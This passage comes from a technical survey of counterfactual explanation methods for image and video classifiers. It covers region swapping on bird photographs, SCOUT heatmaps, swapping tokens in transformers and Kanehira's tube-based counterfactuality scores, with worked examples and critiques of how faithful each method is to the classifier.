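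A second version replaces the trials with gradient-based optimisation. It allows fractions in $\mathbf a$ and $P$, so a swap can partly overwrite several cells with a blend of comparison cells. The entries of $\mathbf a$ and of each row of $P$ must be non-negative and sum to 1, and a penalty on their entropy pushes them towards 0 and 1. On the bird photographs, this continuous relaxation found the same swap as the exhaustive search in 79.98% of cases. On average, the alternative class reached 92% of the probability that it reached with the exhaustive search. The relaxation would be most useful for larger grids, because the number of trials in the exhaustive search grows with the square of the number of cells.

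### A four-cell example

In this invented example, a classifier has two classes and a feature map of four cells. Its decision part adds up a contribution from each cell, and the total is the margin for the alternative class. The classifier returns the alternative class if the margin is positive and the predicted class if it is negative.

| Cell | Contribution in the query image | Contribution in the comparison image |
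|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | +1 |
| 2 | −3 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Margin | −7 | +2 |

The search tries 4 × 4 = 16 swaps. The best swaps replace the −5 with a +1, which raises the margin from −7 to −1. The classifier still returns the predicted class, so the search continues. Replacing the −3 with another +1 raises the margin to +3, and the class changes. The explanation therefore consists of query cells 1 and 2 and the two comparison cells that replaced them.

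In this additive classifier, the search independently selects the query cell that counts most against the alternative class and the comparison cell that counts most for it. Three comparison cells tie at +1, and the search does not favor the one that shows the same body part. If cell 1 shows a beak, the search could replace it with a leg. The mixture's final margin of +3 is also higher than the real comparison image's +2, so the classifier scores the mixture as a stronger example of the alternative class.

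### Results on birds

Goyal and colleagues first tried the method on artificial images divided into nine cells, one of which contained a circle, a square or a triangle. The right answer was known, and the search always found it. On the bird collection, where their VGG-16 network had an accuracy of 79.4%, the search needed an average of 5.3 swaps when the alternative class had similar attributes to the predicted one, and 7.4 when they chose the alternative at random. These searches took 1.34 and 1.85 seconds per image, respectively.

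The 78% agreement across comparison images is reassuring for a user who has to pick one at random. It is weaker evidence that the chosen cell is the right one, because in a purely additive classifier like the one above, the choice of query cell would not depend on the comparison image. The drop to 42% across alternative classes is more informative because it indicates that the method responds to which alternative class the user asked about.

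The marked regions lay on the bird 97% of the time. They were near a labelled body part in 75% of query images and 80% of comparison images, but the two regions showed the same part only 20% of the time. In one pair, the search replaced the query bird's head with the comparison bird's long legs. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) ran the same method on their own VGG-16 and found the same part on both sides of a swap in only 8.3% of cases. They assigned each labelled part to the one cell containing its centre point.

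### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the explanations could teach people to recognise birds. In each session, a participant learned two species from 9 training photographs and then classified 5 new ones without help. After a mistake in training, one group saw the marked regions in two photographs, another saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method, and a third was told only that the answer was wrong. The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning, who completed an average of 6.2 sessions each.

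| Feedback after a mistake | Accuracy on the test photographs |
|---|---|
| Marked regions in both images | 78.77% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 74.29% |
| No explanation | 71.09% |

The order is what the researchers hoped for, but the evidence is weak. They report a confidence level of 87% for the difference from no explanation and 51% for the difference from Grad-CAM, both below the usual standard of 95%. They conclude that comparing counterfactual explanations with heatmaps needs further study. Nine people without a background in machine learning improved from 61.7% to 72.4%, which is consistent with the other results, but the sample is very small.

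Even a clear result would have shown only whether the boxes help people learn, not whether they explain the classifier faithfully. People learn from the boxes when they mark real differences between species. If a classifier relied on the water behind the birds, a faithful explanation would mark the water and teach readers nothing about birds.

### Is the method "faithful by design"?

The claim holds for the swap itself, because the new class probabilities are exactly what the target classifier computes for a given mixed feature map. Concluding that the beak decided the classification requires several further assumptions.

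One assumption is that the classifier responds to the mixed feature map as it would to a real photograph. If the auklet in the photograph had a cormorant's beak, nearly every cell in the grid could differ, because the receptive fields overlap. The swap changes only one of the 49 cells. The classifier was not trained on such combinations, so it may respond differently than it would to a real bird with that beak.

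Drawing the box adds the assumption that the evidence lies inside it. For photographs 224 pixels wide, Vandenhende and colleagues give the width of the receptive field as 212 pixels in VGG-16 and 299 pixels in ResNet-50, another convolutional network. The receptive field of a central cell in VGG-16 therefore covers about 90% of the picture.

Pixels within a receptive field differ in influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the influence approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, and that the area with an effect is a fraction of the theoretical field. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes how to measure this area by taking the gradient of a cell with respect to each pixel and summing over many images. A small box at the centre of the field is therefore a reasonable guess on average, but in a particular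 photograph the cell may have responded to something further out, and the swap cannot show this.

The number of swaps also depends on where the researcher divides the network. Using the same classifier and photographs, Vandenhende and colleagues moved the division in ResNet-50 from the last convolutional block to a slightly earlier one, and the average fell from 8.0 swaps to 3.2. "The smallest change" is therefore smallest only for the chosen layer, and a user who reports the number of swaps should name the layer too.

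Readers can also misinterpret the published bird examples, which mostly mark only the first swap, although changing the class takes five or more. The box shows where a single swap helped the alternative class most, but that swap alone would usually not have changed the class. For some examples, Goyal and colleagues also show a composite, made by pasting the marked region of the comparison image over the marked region of the query image. They present it only as a visualisation, and the classifier never receives it, so a convincing picture of an auklet with a cormorant's beak is no evidence that the classifier would call it a cormorant.

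Anyone who can run the classifier could test the composite. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) builds a similar check into its method. The method divides the image into segments and removes them, starting with those whose removal lowers the predicted class's score most, until the classifier returns another class. For a picture classified as a warplane, removing a few segments changes the answer to "wing". The removed segments are the explanation, and the classifier has already processed the picture without them. A variant lets the user choose the alternative class, and neither version needs a comparison image. But like the concept-erasing method described earlier, the method can only remove evidence.

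### Matching the body parts

A swap that replaces a head with legs may well be faithful to the classifier's arithmetic, but a reader cannot learn much from it. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore add a second criterion to the search, which favours swaps between matching parts. They pass both images through an additional network $u$ that gives similar vectors to cells showing similar things. For query cell $i$ and comparison cell $j$, the matching score is

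$$\mathcal L_s(i,j)=\frac{\exp\big(u(I)_i\cdot u(I')_j/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j'}\exp\big(u(I)_i\cdot u(I')_{j'}/\tau\big)}$$

The scores for one query cell sum to 1 over all comparison cells, and the temperature $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the score favours the best match. The search then picks the swap with the highest value of

$$\log p_{c'}\big(f(I^*)\big)+\lambda\log\mathcal L_s(i,j)$$

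where $p_{c'}$ is the probability of the alternative class and $\lambda$ is 0.4. Suppose the query cell shows a beak, and its dot product is 0.9 with the comparison bird's beak and 0.6 with its leg. The beak's matching score is then about 20 times the leg's. The search will still choose the leg if that makes the alternative class more than about 3.3 times as probable as the beak would. In the four-cell example, where three comparison cells tied, the matching score would settle the choice.

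The target classifier's own features work poorly for this comparison. A bird classifier learns to tell one kind of beak from another, so its features differ between cells that should match. With these features, only 10.1% of swaps exchanged the same part. Vandenhende and colleagues got 22.0% with a network trained on unlabelled photographs, almost the same as the 22.2% they got with a detector trained on labelled bird parts.

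They also let the search draw on several comparison images of the alternative class, since a single photograph may show the bird from the wrong side or hide the important part. This multiplies the number of swaps to test, but matching scores take little computation, so the search calculates them first and runs the classifier only on the 10% of swaps that match best. The table gives the results for VGG-16 on the bird collection.

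| Version of the search | Swaps on labelled parts | Same part in both images | Swaps until the class changes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With matching | 52.1% | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several comparison images | 65.6% | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 69.2% | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, testing only the best 10% | 68.5% | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

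Most of the reduction in swaps comes from the additional comparison images. Matching alone lengthens the explanation from 5.5 swaps to 6.8, because the search gives up some of the swaps that affect the classifier most. Allowing swaps only between cells from the same cluster of similar parts raised the number to 9.3. The figure of about 35% for same-part swaps is probably too low, since a wing can extend over two cells while its labelled centre point lies in only one.

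Vandenhende and colleagues argue that the explanations remain faithful because the additional network influences only which swap the search selects, and the target classifier still computes the class probabilities. This is correct for each swap, but the selection can still hide cues that the classifier relies on. If a classifier relied on a source tag in the corner of a photograph and the comparison images had no tag, the best available swap would replace the tag with something unlike it, and the matching score would penalize that swap. Measuring success by labelled body parts has the same bias, because it assumes that a good bird classifier relies on the bird itself. To check for spurious cues, it makes sense to run the search once with $\lambda=0$ and see whether the marked regions move.

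The same researchers repeated the teaching experiment on a larger scale, with 25 crowd workers and 155 pairs of species. They blurred everything outside the marked regions, hid the species' names, and used one comparison image per explanation to keep the methods comparable. With randomly chosen photographs, people scored 80.5% after seeing matched regions and 76.7% after seeing regions from the original search. With the photographs that matching had improved most, they scored 82.1% and 64.3%. Choosing these photographs favours the new method, but the fall from 76.7% to 64.3% suggests that mismatched parts confuse learners.

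### Naming the attribute inside the box

To find out which attribute of a marked part mattered, Vandenhende and colleagues train a detector that lists the three most likely body parts for the swapped cell, and linear classifiers for 77 part attributes, such as "hooked beak" and "striped wing". These attribute classifiers use the same feature map as the target classifier, here a ResNet-50. The researchers then approximate the target classifier's weights for a class by a weighted sum of the attribute classifiers' weights. This gives each attribute a score for its contribution in the query cell, $s_t$, and in the comparison cell, $s'_t$. The attribute with the largest difference $s'_t-s_t$ best accounts for the change towards the alternative class.

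In one example, the two birds' wings differ in both colour and pattern, and the method selects the pattern. For a Sacred Kingfisher and a Stork-billed Kingfisher, the swap changes both the forehead and the beak, and the method selects the beak's colour. The attribute it ranked first did distinguish the two species being compared in 74.5% of cases, against 67.0% with swaps from the original search.

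These words are more closely tied to the target classifier than the sentences about missing attributes, because the scores come from that classifier's weights and features. But the part detector and the attribute classifiers can be wrong, and the researchers show a failure caused by the attribute classifiers. Also, the 74.5% measures agreement with human labels for the species, so a correct explanation would count as a mistake if the target classifier used the wrong attribute.

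### Multiplying heatmaps instead of searching

Wang and Vasconcelos, who developed *SCOUT*, avoid the search altogether. They combine three heatmaps of the query image, and a location gets a high value only if it speaks for the predicted class, does not speak for the alternative class, and lies where the classifier is confident. Each heatmap assigns a number to every cell. With $\mathbf f_{ij}$ for the cell's vector and $h$ for the output of interest, the number is

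$$a_{ij}(h)=\Big\langle\frac{\partial h}{\partial \mathbf f_{ij}},\,\mathbf f_{ij}\Big\rangle$$

This is a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the cell's vector became zero. The three heatmaps are then multiplied cell by cell:

$$d_{ij}=a_{ij}(h_{\text{predicted}})\cdot\big(\max a(h_{\text{alternative}})-a_{ij}(h_{\text{alternative}})\big)\cdot a_{ij}(s)$$

Here $s$ is a confidence score, for example the highest class probability. In an example with invented values, a bird's crown scores 0.9 for the predicted class and 0.8 for the alternative, and its bill scores 0.6 and 0.1. Subtracting the alternative's scores from 0.9, the highest value in its heatmap, gives 0.1 for the crown and 0.8 for the bill. The confidence map gives 0.5 for the crown and 0.8 for the bill. The crown's product is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045, and the bill's is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384. SCOUT therefore marks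 the bill, whereas an ordinary heatmap would have marked the crown, which both species share. SCOUT then does the same for the comparison image with the two classes exchanged, and keeps the cells above a threshold in each image.

This takes a few gradient computations and no trials. *SCOUT* reports 26.5 explanations per second on VGG-16, compared with 0.02 for the exhaustive search, and 78.5 on ResNet-50, compared with 1.13. Part of the gap on VGG-16 comes from the comparison's use of a 14 × 14 feature map, on which a single round of the search takes 38,416 trials, 16 times as many as on a 7 × 7 grid.

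The accuracy results are less clear. Wang and Vasconcelos counted how often the regions contained body parts whose attributes differ between the two species. On VGG-16 with similar species, SCOUT's precision was 0.64 and the search's was 0.56. Vandenhende and colleagues later tested both methods and found them almost equal on VGG-16, but on ResNet-50 the original search's regions fell on labelled parts 61.4% of the time and SCOUT's only 43.0%. They had to cut SCOUT's heatmaps down to one cell for this comparison, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

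The product of heatmaps is weaker evidence about the classifier than a swap, because the method never puts anything from the comparison image into the query image. It therefore does not test whether the marked difference would change the class, or even raise the alternative's probability. The confidence score can also come from a second network, trained together with the classifier to predict which images are difficult. This version gave the best results in the part test, but its explanations partly reflect a network that has no role in the classifier's decision.

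Wang and Vasconcelos criticised the first teaching study because learners could use cues outside the boxes and could tell the birds apart by colour alone. They chose two warblers that can't be distinguished by colour, darkened everything outside the marked regions, and added two control groups. After ten training pairs, learners who saw SCOUT's regions reached 95%, compared with 60% for those who saw randomly placed regions and 77% for those who saw the whole photographs. The controls make this experiment better than the earlier one, but it covers only one pair of species. In the later study with 155 pairs, people taught with SCOUT's regions averaged 77.4%, within a point of those taught with the original search.

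### Keeping the search on the object

Recent successors mostly try to make the search faster and its results easier to read. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) uses a segmentation model to outline the bird or dog in both photographs and allows swaps only within the outlines. It also ranks the query's cells with a heatmap and tries the most important first. On the bird collection with VGG-16, this reduced the average number of swaps from 3.9 to 3.8 and raised the share on labelled parts from 68.5% to 70.3%. Producing all the explanations in one test took 32 minutes instead of 65.

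The gain in speed is useful, but the outline rules out some explanations. If the classifier relies on the water or on a source tag, no permitted swap can reveal it, and the search will return the best explanation that involves the bird. Some of the improvement on labelled parts is also to be expected, because the researchers gave the segmentation model the labelled points as hints about where the animal was. They acknowledge that depending on an outside model may make the method less interpretable, and plan to replace it with information from inside the classifier.

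Restrictions can also stop the search from finding any counterfactual. Chowdhury and colleagues object that region-swapping methods often fail to converge. An unrestricted search can usually keep copying cells until the class changes, but a restricted one can run out of candidates. In the 2025 experiments, the search found 4,407 counterfactuals when it could use all the ranked query cells, but only 2,413 when it was limited to the top-ranked cells that made up a tenth of the total weight.

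In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), the same three researchers, Zhang, Yin and Lee, use a related method to explain misclassifications. To find the cell that contributed most to the error, they weaken the misclassified image's feature map around each position in turn and record how far the classifier's score falls. They call this an approximate Shapley value, after a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A true Shapley value averages over all combinations of cells, but this one only compares the full map with versions that each have one spot weakened. The method then replaces the highest-scoring cell with a similar one from a set of 20 correctly classified images, and repeats the process until the classifier gives the right answer.

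The user then sees one map of features that supported the wrong class and another of features that support the right one. For a Cactus Wren misclassified as a roadrunner, the first map marks the head and the second marks the feet. Generating an explanation takes 5.2 seconds, compared with 6.7 seconds for the original search on the same machine.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) edits the contents of cells without using a comparison image. It finds directions in the feature map that stand for concepts, such as "road" or "building", and replaces one concept with another in the cells where the first occurs. In its example, a network classifies a photograph as a driveway with 69% confidence. Replacing the road with a building changes the class to an apartment building with 22% confidence, and replacing the building with an airplane changes it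 to a runway with 57%. Removing the road or the building without replacing it does not change the class, so a method that only removes evidence would have missed both changes.

### Transformers, whose cells can see the whole image

All the swapping experiments on birds and dogs described above used VGG-16 or ResNet-50, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each one. In every layer, attention lets each token take in information from all the others. An additional class token collects the information used for the classification. The patch tokens form a grid, so the swapping formula still applies. But after the first attention layer, a token's receptive field can be the whole image, so the token may no longer describe the patch at its position in the grid.

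Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, carried out such swaps in a transformer trained to count black shapes on a white grid. The first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the same square. In the early layers, copying the rectangle's token into the second image changed the count from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, copying the square's token had the same effect, even though the square looked identical in both images, because the token had picked up information about the rest of the first image. A user shown a box around the square would wrongly conclude that the two squares differed. The researchers saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. With more shapes, the swaps moved the count towards that of the source image, but often not all the way.

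In the final layers, swapping the shapes' tokens had no effect, and only the class token mattered. The original recipe therefore doesn't work on the last feature map if the classifier uses only the class token there, because all 2,401 swaps give the same result. Some transformers also use the average of the last layer's patch tokens, so swapping those tokens can change the output.

Choosing tokens by what they seem to represent is risky too. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, applied the classifier's final step to each patch token separately and compared the correct-class scores of object and background tokens. In ViT-B/16, a standard transformer classifier, the object's tokens scored higher in 98.4% of images. In DeiT-S/16, a similar classifier with a different training procedure, they scored higher in only 1.4%. Both classifiers had high accuracy. The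 researchers also proved that a small transformer can implement the same optimal classification rule with either pattern. Their experiments involved reading tokens, not swapping them, but they suggest that the token at the beak's position may not represent the beak.

Swaps between transformer tokens can still give sensible results. In an example from *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations* (2023), replacing a car's token in a highway picture with an aircraft's token from an airport picture made the model classify the highway as an airport. A user can check whether a box is justified by repeating the swap at several layers and including a control like the identical squares, where the two regions look the same and swapping them should have no effect. Swapping the pixels before the first layer avoids the problem of mixed tokens, but it requires running the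 whole network for every trial and leaves visible seams in the picture.

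## Scoring regions of video frames together with an attribute

Swapping patches requires a second image to copy from, and it marks a place in a single picture. In a video, the object that determines the class usually moves and may be visible for only part of the clip. Kanehira and colleagues use no comparison clip and instead train an additional layer on the target classifier's features to score every combination of class, attribute, place and time. They use these scores to find a tube and an attribute that together are evidence for the predicted class and against the alternative.

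### Computing the counterfactuality score

The target classifier in their experiments is a convolutional network that takes 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels. The researchers train it, then freeze its weights so that training the explanation layer cannot change its decisions. The network's pooling reduces the height and width of the frames but not their number, so the feature map has one grid of cells for each of the 16 frames.

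Write $\mathbf h[i,j,t]$ for the vector in the cell at position $(i,j)$ in frame $t$. The added layer has a set of weights $\mathbf w_{cs}$ for each pair of a class $c$ and an attribute $s$, and gives the cell the score

$$m_{cs}[i,j,t]=\mathbf w_{cs}\cdot\mathbf h[i,j,t]$$

A high score for "pole vault" and "with pole" means the cell looks like a pole vault in which someone is using a pole. With 16 classes and 39 attributes, the layer produces 624 score maps for each clip.

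To explain why the classifier chose class $c$ and not class $c'$, the system subtracts the alternative class's map from the predicted class's map for the same attribute. It then adds up the differences along a tube $R$ and applies a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$y=\sigma\Big(\sum_{(i,j,t)\in R}\big(m_{cs}[i,j,t]-m_{c's}[i,j,t]\big)\Big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

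The result $y$ is the counterfactuality score. A cell showing the stadium might score 2 for both classes and contribute nothing, while a cell showing the pole might score 4 for pole vault and 1 for long jump and contribute 3. Because $y$ sums these differences, a long tube with weak evidence can score as high as a short one with strong evidence. For example, twelve cells with a difference of 0.5 contribute as much as two with a difference of 3.

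The full system also scores boxes of different sizes and shapes (2 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 2 and 3 × 3 cells), using features from the last two convolutional layers.

### Finding the best tube

A tube can start and end in any frame, and it can move by at most one cell in each direction between consecutive frames, which gives nine possible moves each time. Ignoring the edges of the grid, about 200 trillion 16-frame tubes start from any one cell, far too many to check individually.

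Kanehira and colleagues instead adapt an existing algorithm for detecting events in videos. It extends Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The video algorithm goes through the frames in order and records, for each position, the highest total of any tube that ends there. In the example below, each frame has only three positions, arranged in a row. The second column contains the differences between the two classes' scores.

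| Frame | Score differences at positions 1, 2 and 3 | Best total of a tube ending there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −2, 0 | 1, −2, 0 |
| 2 | −1, 3, −1 | 0, 4, −1 |
| 3 | −4, 1, 2 | 0, 5, 6 |
| 4 | −3, −2, −1 | 2, 4, 5 |

In frame 2, a tube can reach position 2 from any position in frame 1. The highest total in frame 1 is 1, so the new total is 3 + 1 = 4. A tube can reach position 3 only from positions 2 and 3, whose totals are −2 and 0. Neither would raise the total, so the algorithm starts a new tube with a total of −1.

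The highest total in the table is 6, at position 3 in frame 3. Tracing back from there gives a tube that moves from position 1 to 2 to 3, with scores of 1, 3 and 2. It stops before frame 4, where every score is negative. The sigmoid of 6 is 0.998, so this tube would have a counterfactuality score close to the maximum.

Standard neural network operations can carry out the same search. If $M_t$ contains the score differences in frame $t$ and $S_t$ the best totals, then

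$$S_t=M_t+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{maxpool}(S_{t-1})\big)$$

Max-pooling replaces each total with the highest among itself and its neighbours, which selects the best predecessor. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which corresponds to starting a new tube. For frame 2 in the example, max-pooling turns the totals (0, 4, −1) into (4, 4, 4). ReLU leaves these unchanged, and adding the differences for frame 3 gives (0, 5, 6), as in the table. A final maximum over all positions and frames returns 6.

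Kanehira and colleagues call this layer maximum subpath pooling. It needs one pass through the clip, and backpropagation can train the weights before it. The gradient also shows which cells form the tube, because the derivative of the maximum is 1 for cells on the best path and 0 for all others.

### Why training uses the worst tube

The training videos have attribute labels for the whole clip, but no marked regions. Nobody had to write down reasons against a class either. If a clip belongs to one class, it does not belong to any of the others, so each clip provides an example for every possible alternative. For a clip with the attributes $\mathcal S(x)$, the loss is

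$$\ell=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S(x)|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S(x)}\;\sum_{c'\neq c}-\log\Big(\min_R y\Big)$$

The researchers draw the class $c$ from the target classifier's output probabilities, not from the true labels. The added layer therefore learns to match the classifier's predictions, including some of its mistakes.

Because the formula takes a minimum, training uses the tube with the lowest score. In the example, this tube's values are −2, −1, −4 and −3, which add up to −10, so its loss is about 10. The best tube's loss is only 0.0025, so training on it would hardly change the weights. Raising the lowest score also guarantees that all other tubes score at least as high. To explain a new clip, the system searches for the tube and attribute with the highest score, because the user wants the strongest evidence. It can also return several attributes, each with its own best tube.

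Training on the worst tube may lead the layer to mark evidence everywhere in the clip, although its purpose is to locate the evidence. This is because the loss is lowest when every part of the clip favours the predicted class, including the sky and the crowd.

Kanehira and colleagues also justify the loss with information theory. They use mutual information, which here measures how much the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class, given the clip and the region. They derive a lower bound on this quantity from the log-probability of the right class, given the attribute and region. They replace the average over regions with the worst region, and the choice among all classes with a separate comparison against each alternative. The result is the negative of the loss, so training raises the lower bound.

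This explains the form of the loss but guarantees little, because a lower bound made of log-probabilities is never positive and mutual information is never negative anyway. The bound also concerns the probabilities defined by the added layer, which may not reflect how the target classifier reaches its decision.

### Masking the tube

Kanehira and colleagues tested the system on Olympic Sports, which has 783 videos of 16 sports, and UCF101-24, which has 3,204 videos of 24 actions. Crowd workers assigned attributes to all the videos and drew boxes around those attributes in the test videos.

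To test a tube, the researchers set its pixels to zero and ran the target classifier again. The probability of the predicted class fell in 89% of cases on Olympic Sports and 88% on UCF101-24. The baseline for Olympic Sports, which masked a 32 × 32 square in the centre of every frame, lowered the probability in 76% of cases. The baseline for UCF101-24, which masked a box around the person performing the action, lowered it in 68%.

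The test counts any decrease, however small, so it gives little information about how important the region was. In about a third of cases, covering the actor box did not lower the probability of the predicted action. In those clips, the classifier may have relied on the surroundings, which a person explaining the action would probably not mention.

Neither baseline takes the alternative class into account. A second measure, negative class accuracy, tests whether the tube explains the alternative the user asked about. If the tube shows why a clip is a pole vault and not a long jump, masking it should make "long jump" more probable. The researchers mask the tube, rank the classes other than the predicted one by how much their probability increased, and check whether the alternative is among the top one, three or five.

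For the three most probable alternatives, the requested class was among the top three increases 62% of the time on Olympic Sports and 64% on UCF101-24, compared with 45% for both baselines. The results were similar when the classifier had two or three fully connected layers instead of one.

The top-three measure is fairly lenient. If masking any large part of a clip made the three most probable alternatives rise the most, a method that returned the same tube for all three questions would score 100%. Checking only the largest increase would be stricter, because a single tube could be right for at most one of the three questions.

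Kanehira and colleagues restate their explanations as conditionals, saying that the clip would be in the alternative class if the region and attribute were missing. Negative class accuracy is weaker evidence for that claim than a flip rate, because an alternative can have the largest increase and still be far less probable than the predicted class. Masking can also hide the pole, but it cannot add the sand pit that the classifier might need to return "long jump".

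### Why unlikely alternatives are harder

The system's lead over the baseline shrank when the researchers included less probable alternatives. They suggest that very different classes share no pattern that would identify the difference. A pole vault differs from a high jump mainly by the pole, which a tube can follow, but it differs from bowling in almost every way, so no single region accounts for the classifier's choice.

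The measure may add to the problem because it ranks increases in probability by their absolute size. Suppose that masking the tube raises "high jump" from 10% to 20% and "bowling" from 0.01% to 1%. Bowling becomes a hundred times as probable, but its increase is about a tenth of high jump's, so a tube could contain the main evidence against bowling and still fail the test.

Kanehira and colleagues do not consider this a serious weakness, since people mostly ask about classes that are hard to tell apart. That is reasonable for someone learning to recognise actions, but less reassuring for someone investigating a strange error, where the classifier may have given the correct class almost no probability.

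### Does the tube show the named attribute?

Concept accuracy measures whether the attribute named by the system is among the attributes whose crowd-drawn boxes overlap most with the tube. The researchers use only clips that the classifier got right.

| | Best match | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Sports, Kanehira and colleagues' system | 13% | 38% | 59% |
| Olympic Sports, baseline | 2% | 7% | 12% |
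| UCF101-24, Kanehira and colleagues' system | 14% | 41% | 65% |
| UCF101-24, baseline | 2% | 7% | 13% |

The baseline combines the centre square or actor box with a random attribute from the whole list. With about 40 attributes, guessing would give roughly 2.5%, 7.5% and 12.5%, so the baseline performs at chance.

The low scores for the best match are partly due to the list of attributes. According to the supplementary material by Kanehira and colleagues, the list includes "Run", "Slow run" and "Fast run", as well as "With Pole", "One hand holding pole" and "Two hand holding pole". If several attributes have nearly the same box, small differences in how people drew the boxes determine which one matches best. The list also includes "Indoor" and "outdoor", which have no particular location.

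The scores can also be read less favourably, because they rise almost in proportion to the number of matches allowed. This would happen if the system named attributes present in the clip but its tubes did not locate them. With seven or eight marked attributes in a clip, choosing one at random would score about 13% when only the best match counts and about 65% when any of the top five counts. A baseline that chose randomly among the clip's own attributes would show whether the tubes contribute anything, which the published baseline is too weak to show.

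### Attributes that both classes have

Pole vaulters and long jumpers both run, so "Run" should not explain why a clip shows one and not the other. Subtracting the two classes' scores might seem to remove such attributes, but the formula for the weights prevents it. To save parameters, Kanehira and colleagues build each pair's weights from one vector for the class and one for the attribute:

$$\mathbf w_{cs}=\mathbf w_c\circ\mathbf w_s+\mathbf w_c+\mathbf w_s$$

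where $\circ$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Subtracting the alternative class's weights gives

$$\mathbf w_{cs}-\mathbf w_{c's}=(\mathbf w_c-\mathbf w_{c'})\circ(\mathbf 1+\mathbf w_s)$$

The separate $\mathbf w_s$ term is gone, so an attribute does not raise the score merely by being visible. The remaining term is the difference between the classes, with the attribute adjusting how much each feature counts.

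An invented example has two features, one for a pole and one for a runner. The difference between the class vectors is (1, −0.2), the attribute vector is (1, 0) for "With Pole" and (0, 1) for "Run", and both features equal 1 in every cell of a four-cell tube. Each cell scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for "With Pole" and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for "Run", so the tube's counterfactuality scores are 0.999 and 0.92, respectively. "Run" scores highly because the tube contains a pole, even though running does not separate the two sports.

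The loss makes this more likely because it rewards high scores for every attribute of a clip against every other class, even when that class has the attribute too. It also has no term that directly lowers the score of an attribute the clip lacks. The most distinctive attribute may still come first, as it does here, but a shared one can easily come second or third. Users with attribute labels for both classes can remove the shared ones before showing the explanation.

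### How faithful the two halves are

The tube and the attribute relate to the target classifier differently. The tube is based on the classifier's features, and the masking test runs the classifier itself, which provides direct evidence about the tube. However, a black patch moving through a video is unnatural input and may change the output for reasons unrelated to what it covers.

The added layer learns its own weights for each class instead of using those of the classifier's decision part, so it can find differences between classes in features that the decision part ignores. The search rules also make the tube's path smooth, so its smoothness is not evidence that the classifier tracked an object from frame to frame.

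The evidence for the attribute is weaker. The researchers never change the attribute in a clip to see whether the classifier responds. If they had swapped the labels "With Pole" and "Track" throughout the training data, the explanations would name the wrong attributes, but the classifier and its predictions would stay the same. Concept accuracy would detect this error, but only by comparing the explanations with people's labels. Vandenhende and colleagues' attribute scores for birds are more closely connected to the classifier because they come from decomposing its weights.

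Kanehira's thesis, *Generating Multimodal Explanations of Visual Categorization based on Mutual Information Maximization*, which includes the same system, explicitly states that fidelity to the classifier "can be rephrased by discriminativeness", meaning that an explanation should contain information that helps to identify the predicted class. This is a lower standard than faithfulness. In the horse photographs with a source tag, an explanation that points to the horse would meet this standard even when the classifier relied on the tag.

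### Separate masks for where and when

Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, call the tube system closely related early work on video counterfactuals, though the system does not generate edited videos. Most later methods for scoring regions or concepts in videos explain only the predicted class, but their tests are often more thorough.

A tube combines the place and time of the evidence in one result. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, instead compute two masks for a frozen classifier, one for place and one for time. If a classifier labels a clip "put down plate", it may have recognised the plate and guessed the action, or recognised the downward movement and guessed the object. A classifier that relies on the plate could fail when a hand covers the plate, and one that relies on the movement could fail when someone puts down a lid.

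The appearance mask selects pixels, and the method blurs the rest. Blurring disturbs the input less than blacking out pixels because it preserves the rough colours and layout. The motion mask selects frames, and the method replaces each unselected frame with a copy of the nearest selected one, which stops the movement while keeping the picture realistic. Over 500 steps, an optimiser adjusts both masks together so that the classifier keeps its prediction with as few pixels and frames as possible. A penalty applies only if a mask exceeds its budget, so the masks can be smaller when a clip needs less evidence. This takes about 12 seconds per clip and requires no attribute labels or separately trained explanation layer.

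The main experiments use first-person videos of kitchen work and classifiers that predict a verb and a noun separately. On EPIC-Kitchens-55, with a convolutional classifier, the masks kept 10.3% of the pixels and 24.5% of the frames. Removing the selected frames changed the predicted verb in 62% of clips, compared with 20% and 21% for two earlier methods that the researchers had extended with a motion mask. On EGTEA Gaze+, another kitchen dataset, the figures were 82%, 11% and 12%.

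These comparisons are stronger than one with a centre crop because the competing masks are also optimised on the classifier. The method did less well on Something-Something V2, which covers 174 hand movements with objects, such as pushing something from left to right. Its classes do not divide into verbs and nouns, so Vasu and colleagues guided the motion mask towards frames with a lot of visible movement. The selected frames contained some of the evidence, but keeping only those frames preserved the classifier's prediction in just 13% of clips.

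The masks can also reveal possible shortcuts. For the verb "wash", the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 of the 8 frames, yet the classifier remained about 90% confident. The classifier may recognise washing from a still picture of a sink. Vasu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test and acknowledge that separate masks do not guarantee separate causes. In their measurements, the verb output influenced the appearance mask almost as strongly as the noun output did, and the noun output influenced the motion mask more strongly than the verb output.

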